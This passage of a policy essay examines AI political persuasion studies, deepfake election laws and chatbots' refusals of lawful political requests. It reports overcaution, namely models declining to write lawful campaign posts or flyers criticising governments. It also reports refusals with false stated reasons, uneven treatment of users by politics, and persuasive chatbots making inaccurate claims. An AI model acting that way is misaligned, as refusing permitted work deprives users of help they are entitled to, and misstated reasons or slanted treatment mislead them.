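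The companion study in *Nature*, by Lin and colleagues, recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and assigned each a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift lasted a month, as Vargiu and Nai report. The effect was larger among opponents, with the pro-Harris chatbot moving likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The scale measures preference between the candidates, so a 2-point shift does not mean that 2 per cent of people changed their vote. In experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all the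 chatbots to stick to facts.

Later experiments compared chatbots with persuasion methods that campaigns already use. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, while a short campaign video raised it by about 14. On the minimum wage, the effects were 14 and 6 points, though the video figure came from an earlier study because the video in the new study failed to play. The comparison is a little unfair to the video, which lasted at most a minute, while a typical chatbot conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

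Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare and to win. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. After eight hours of coaching with the same AI, the debaters remained about 4 points behind. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and in messages of about 50 words, down from an average of 294.

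In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A chatbot conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised, so for a campaign the effect looks more like mobilising supporters than converting opponents.

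Participants in all of these studies were paid, and those in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas voters at home can close the chat. Voters may also resent being approached. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them, reports one penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) suggests that rivals could use counterspeech by warning voters that a chatbot is slanted.

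After these experiments, objectors can no longer say that a state defending a persuasion ban is only guessing that AI moves voters. But the experiments also help the objectors, because the chatbots' advantage came largely from supplying more information faster, which is hard to call a harm. The chatbots' inaccurate claims are a more conventional target for regulation, though *Alvarez* protects many of them. A rule against inaccuracy might also affect the right more, given the errors in the *Nature* experiments, and would invite accusations of the partisan enforcement that Justice Breyer worried about.

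A ban would also fail to stop some of the people it targets. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A foreign influence operation could run such a model on its own computers and ignore the ban, while Ortiz's volunteer would obey it.

### Whether deepfakes have changed elections

FIRE and TechFreedom say that nothing suggests deepfakes have had a meaningful effect on American elections. Their sources include a review by Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. The two computer scientists examined every case in a database that the magazine *WIRED* kept during the 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and some campaigns had used AI to translate or to produce material cheaply. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones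 without AI at little cost. The review is good evidence about what people used AI for, but it did not measure how the fakes affected voters, and it covered only cases that journalists happened to notice.

It also describes an election in which campaigns hardly used the technology. By mid-October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 political ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Spending to promote such ads in the midterms reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 cycle's total, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). These totals include ads that used AI without faking a candidate.

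Javaid (2026) is headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans lost heavily, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his Senate race. These results only weakly support the objectors' view, because a party can lose badly and still gain votes from its ads. Measuring the ads' effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads may backfire.

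Some harms would also not show up in vote totals. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), experts say that voters might start to doubt real footage. A fake released two days before a town council election could decide the result without showing up in national figures. Strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, so this uncertainty helps the objectors in court, but it does not establish that deepfakes are harmless.

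### Whether the laws chill speech

Objectors also need evidence for their own claim of harm, that these laws silence lawful speakers. Their main figure comes from a national voter survey that Morning Consult conducted for FIRE, which published the results in June 2025. Twenty-eight per cent said they would be less likely to share content if the government regulated AI-made or AI-altered material. More than half feared that making it a crime to publish altered political content could chill legitimate commentary, and 81 per cent worried that officials could misuse election-related AI rules to suppress criticism.

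FIRE is a party to the dispute, and its article on the poll does not give the number of people surveyed or the full questions. The 28 per cent figure also reflects what people expect they would do, and people predict their own behaviour badly. It does not distinguish people who would stop posting parodies from those who would stop passing on convincing fakes, which is what the laws are meant to deter.

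The answers also depended heavily on wording. When asked to choose, voters preferred protecting free speech to stopping deceptive content by 47 per cent to 37. Yet 74 per cent agreed that protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech, and 77 per cent wanted free speech to be the government's main priority in AI law, so a large share of voters must have agreed with both. And 60 per cent thought AI content a greater threat to elections than government regulation of it, which is hard to reconcile with FIRE's conclusion that Americans worry more about the regulation. FIRE itself reports most of the figures that weaken its case.

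There is less evidence of what people did. Kohls's fear of reposting his video and the accusation against the Montana group show that the threat is real for some speakers, but not how many stay silent. FIRE and TechFreedom also predict that platforms will remove even obscure posts in case one later goes viral. Because California has not enforced AB 2655, nobody has been able to test this prediction.

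Deepfake laws do not appear to have chilled professional campaigns. Campaigns greatly increased their spending on AI ads while most states had such laws in force, and more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Some of those ads needed no label under the laws that applied to them. Campaigns also have lawyers to advise them on this, unlike most people deciding whether to repost a meme. A count of what ordinary users posted before and after a state's law took effect would be better evidence of chill than the poll or the ad spending.

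## The case against chatbots refusing political requests

Deepfake laws apply to people who have already made or shared something, whereas a chatbot that refuses a request follows a company's rule and never produces the text. Critics of these refusals often treat three different situations as one.

A chatbot can refuse several kinds of political request. Suppose a volunteer for Councillor Ortiz asks a chatbot whether the town should keep its swimming pool. If it replies that it doesn't take sides, it is declining to give its own opinion. If she then asks for a leaflet arguing that the pool should stay and it refuses, it is declining to write one-sided text for a user. If she finally asks for 4,000 messages, each tailored to one household, and it refuses, it is declining to produce targeted persuasion for a campaign.

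Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to write a leaflet, give its opinion on a pool, and write 4,000 messages. The free-speech objection is strongest if the chatbot refuses to write the leaflet, which would be her own lawful speech. She loses much less if it won't give its opinion on the pool, because she doesn't need that opinion to express her own. The 4,000 messages are lawful too, but someone running a network of fake residents would make the same request, and the company may be unable to tell which of them is asking.

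A single refusal rate for political requests would hide differences in how models treat each kind of request. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, reports its March 2026 tests in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write a protest flyer or satirical poem about a government, but it was among the models most reluctant to say whether anyone should support that government.

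### What the companies allow

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias "in any direction", according to its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), and to be objective by default "with the user in control", which leaves room for a user to ask for something slanted. The limits concern the text's effect on other people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook for its models, prohibits "targeted or scaled" manipulation and uses that erode participation in civic processes. The company's October 2025 usage policy went further and barred political campaigning and lobbying, even when honest. Taken literally, that ban covers the pool leaflet as well as the household messages.

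Anthropic trains its Claude models to be politically even-handed. Its published test pairs requests from opposing sides and checks that the model helps both equally, so one-sided writing is acceptable. Until September 2025, Anthropic's usage policy broadly barred campaign and lobbying content. The revised policy barred deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. Under it, Ortiz's volunteer would get help with her leaflet but not with her household messages.

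The Future of Free Speech (2025) reviewed the rules on hate speech and disinformation in force at Google, Meta and xAI in mid-2025. Google defined disinformation broadly, and Meta banned it without defining it. xAI had no rule on either subject, but it told users not to mislead people about the nature and source of Grok's output, which would still prohibit a campaign bot from posing as a neighbour. None of these rules would prevent someone from using a chatbot to write an honest political leaflet.

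Grok 4 Fast and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick almost never refused to give an opinion in the Oversight Board's tests. Gemini 3 Flash refused more often, as if Google had made an effort like Anthropic's, though Google has announced none.

Since 2024 the companies have mostly loosened their limits. OpenAI rewrote its *Model Spec* in February 2025 to promise "intellectual freedom" without "arbitrary restrictions", according to heise online's *Model Specs*. Meta says Llama 4 refuses under 2 per cent of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. In April 2025, OpenAI also downgraded persuasion in the framework it uses to judge a model's dangers. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming.

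### The charge of paternalism

Adults may lawfully argue that a pool should close or that one country is to blame for a war. Critics of chatbot refusals say a company that sells a writing tool should not decide which of these arguments it will help customers make. FIRE uses the term "Preemptive Safetyism" for when a company or government treats some speech as inherently harmful and blocks it before anyone has created it.

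The main evidence comes from The Future of Free Speech, whose director is also a senior fellow at FIRE. In August and September 2025, its researchers gave each of eight models 64 lawful but contentious requests. They asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 requests and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. Subjects included transgender athletes, reparations for slavery, and whether Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election threatened democracy. The table shows the share of requests that the American models accepted.

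| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | Same company, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | no figure |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | no figure |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |

The 2024 figures are out of date. Anthropic's model at the time wrote none of the Facebook posts. The comparison between the two rounds is also rough, because the researchers added prompts after the first.

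Claude Sonnet 4 supplied every argument but refused to write 17 of the 40 posts, and GPT-5 refused 13. A user who has the arguments can turn them into a post herself, so these refusals probably delayed her by a few minutes. For the same reason, they can hardly have protected anyone, so they are hard to defend as a safety measure.

The test has limits. The researchers chose the subjects themselves and submitted each request only once. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contradicted the user, but not if it fulfilled the request and added counterarguments. The companies have since replaced these models.

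A refusal differs from a law because the user can go elsewhere. Someone whom Claude turned down in 2025 could have opened Grok. But Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), of the same think tank, worried that chatbots' limits could spread into email, word processors and web search, where people don't choose the model. The Oversight Board similarly argues that a restriction in an underlying model can carry over into every product other firms build on it, and that users may never learn of it.

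The Board's own results are the best current evidence for the paternalism charge. Its researchers asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising leaders and institutions in ten places, half of which enforce laws against such criticism. They sent the requests from Australia, where none of those laws apply. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about places without such enforcement, such as Britain and Chile, and 34 per cent about places with it, such as China and Thailand. Between the two groups, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 16 to 59 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 1 to 30 per cent, while GPT-5.2's stayed at about a quarter.

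The explanations were often wrong as well. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Xi Jinping on the ground that it couldn't criticise "any other political leader" either, but it wrote one against Donald Trump all five times it was asked. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be training data, deliberate rules or both. It tested the bare models with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so app users may get different results.

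Users can't find the real rule by reading the policies. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, judged them by Article 19 of the main United Nations treaty on civil rights, under which a restriction on speech must be clear, serve a recognised aim and go no further than necessary. No company with a disinformation rule both defined the term and named the harm it wanted to prevent. This is the vagueness objection from American law, applied to companies. The think tank concedes that the treaty doesn't bind companies and that it is unclear how it applies to private chats. Having few rules also helps a company's score in the think tank's ranking. Grok 4 came first, and its maker, which had no rules on hate speech or disinformation, got by far the highest marks for policy.

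How a chatbot refuses may matter too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that most of the 16 models they tested justified refusals by calling the request wrong, not by citing a company rule. The test requests were harmful, though, so the finding does not show that chatbots give the same kind of justification when they refuse to write a political leaflet.

### The charge of bias

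The charge of bias is that chatbots refuse one political side more than the other, however much they refuse overall. It began with anecdotes. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* recounts that ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden. The think tank's 2024 report found that chatbots would often help one side of an argument and not the other, but it described its own evidence as anecdotal, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. Those models have long since been replaced, and better tests now exist.

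The test closest to the leaflet request comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for and against each subject in 50 matched pairs, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. GPT-5.5 listed ten harms when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique with reminders that Muslims are diverse.

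The researchers also ran Anthropic's paired test of even-handedness, which credits a model for helping both sides with an acceptable request or refusing both an unacceptable one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 per cent, GPT-5.5 90 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 82, while Grok 4.3 came last with 53. An earlier Grok had topped The Future of Free Speech's ranking for openness by accepting every request, so a company that does well on openness may not do well on even-handedness.

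The paper's own two scores need careful reading. One measures how far the tone and framing of paired answers diverge, and GPT-5.5 scored only 38 per cent. The other, "Helpfulness Consistency", averages the helpfulness of all the answers, so a model that fully helped the left and ignored the right would score about the same as one that half-helped both. Neither score shows which side was treated better. The pairs are also debatable, because Islam is not a left-wing religion in the way that gun control is a left-wing policy. GPT-5.5 graded the answers, including its own, although the rankings held when other models did the grading.

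Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, measured something else: whether a chatbot will give its own view, and to whom. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, the "user" revealed a political leaning through small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. A reply that laid out both sides without choosing counted as a refusal. On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 76, Mistral 78, Grok 85, Claude 92 and Gemma 100. (Gemma is a Google model that anyone can download, not the company's Gemini assistant.)

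That 100 per cent does not amount to censorship, because Gemma explained both positions at length and users could still ask for an essay defending either. The fairness problem in the audit is that users' chances of getting an answer varied with their politics. GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives somewhat more often than liberals. Claude did the reverse, taking a position in 35 per cent of its replies to strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. Some of those conservatives got a liberal answer, so being answered wasn't always an advantage. GPT-5.5, which answered nearly everyone, gave strong liberals firmly pro-choice answers and strong conservatives a compromise.

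The evidence supports a charge of uneven treatment much better than the common charge that chatbots silence conservatives. Which side is treated worse depends on the company, the subject and the kind of request, and it changes over time. Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often than the earlier Grok 3 did and no longer adapted its answers to liberals. When refusals were counted as neutral, its average position was almost the same as Grok 3's.

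Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system to detect such changes. Every two weeks it prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics. This tests whether a model will reproduce neutral text on a sensitive subject, but not how it handles requests for opinions or persuasion. Refusals were rare, between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent, and many were unrelated to politics. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the text. But GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel rose sharply in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing to repeat text about medication abortion in September. Neither change was announced.

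### The companies' replies

Companies defend a chatbot's silence about its own politics as impartiality. A newspaper can endorse a candidate because readers know whose view it is and can buy another paper, but a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult for facts is in a different position. OpenAI argues that people will learn from ChatGPT only if they trust it to be objective, and its *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) adds that users should make up their own minds. This is a good reason for a chatbot to withhold its opinions, but it doesn't justify refusing the leaflet request, because that user has already made up her mind.

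The companies worry that mass persuasion with chatbots could be abused at scale. The experiments on chatbots' persuasiveness lend this concern some support, as does the difficulty of telling a volunteer from an impostor. But a rule against all campaigning restricts honest campaigners as well as impostors. A company can see how an account behaves, so it could act against thousands of messages from invented residents and leave an honest campaign alone. That would satisfy much of the free-speech objection, but it would require closer monitoring of what customers write.

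OpenAI has also asked the public what limits its chatbots should have. It reports that people's rankings of possible answers matched its *Model Spec* about 80 per cent of the time, but the disagreements clustered around speech, including political content. Public support for OpenAI's general approach is therefore weakest on the questions in dispute here.

The companies' last reply is that the law lets them choose what their products write, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not firms. If those choices count as the companies' own speech, the Constitution also protects them.

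### Why a government order is a poor remedy

Free-speech objectors think chatbots refuse too many political requests, but a law forcing a company to write what it would rather not is a speech restriction of the kind they oppose. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speakers to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". Whether a chatbot's output gets the same protection as a social media feed is unsettled. If it doesn't, the state could forbid refusals, but objectors would also lose their best defence against a ban on AI persuasion.

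In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that limits federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Governments have wide freedom to decide what they buy, and the order does not tell companies what to offer the public. It also accepts partisan content that a user has asked for, so it is aimed at the model's own slant.

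The difficulty is the order's definition of neutrality, which names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must not favour but gives no example from the right. A company that wants federal contracts may also find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain two. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which is not an ally of the companies, attacked the policy in August 2025 as a threat to civil liberties.

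State officials have applied pressure more directly. Also in July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey relied on consumer-protection law, treating the ranking as possibly deceptive to customers. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and investigating one because it is unfavourable to the president gives companies a reason to refuse such questions in future. FIRE's general position applies to both episodes, since it opposes banning AI from controversial political topics and fears censorship by "powerful corporate or political actors".

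This kind of pressure makes it harder to tell why companies have recently loosened their restrictions. OpenAI revised its rules weeks after Trump took office, and some observers suspected it was trying to please the new administration. The company said it was giving users more control, Tech Edition reports. New refusals can raise similar suspicions. Dai and colleagues noticed that GPT-5's refusals on medication abortion began as Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits over abortion pills sent by post, but they had no evidence that one caused the other.

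The Oversight Board proposes that companies publish the government demands they receive, including informal ones, and tell users when a refusal is due to a law or company policy. Companies could do this voluntarily, which would avoid the constitutional problem. The disclosures would also let users check whether a stated rule exists, which the Board's researchers could not do.

A neutrality mandate could produce more refusals. Phan and colleagues point out that a model can look balanced by hedging every answer. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's own instructions for even-handedness, the answers became more balanced in tone and less helpful by about the same amount. A company that faced penalties for bias but none for being unhelpful would have good reason to accept that tradeoff, and its chatbot would refuse to write the leaflet for Ortiz's volunteer.
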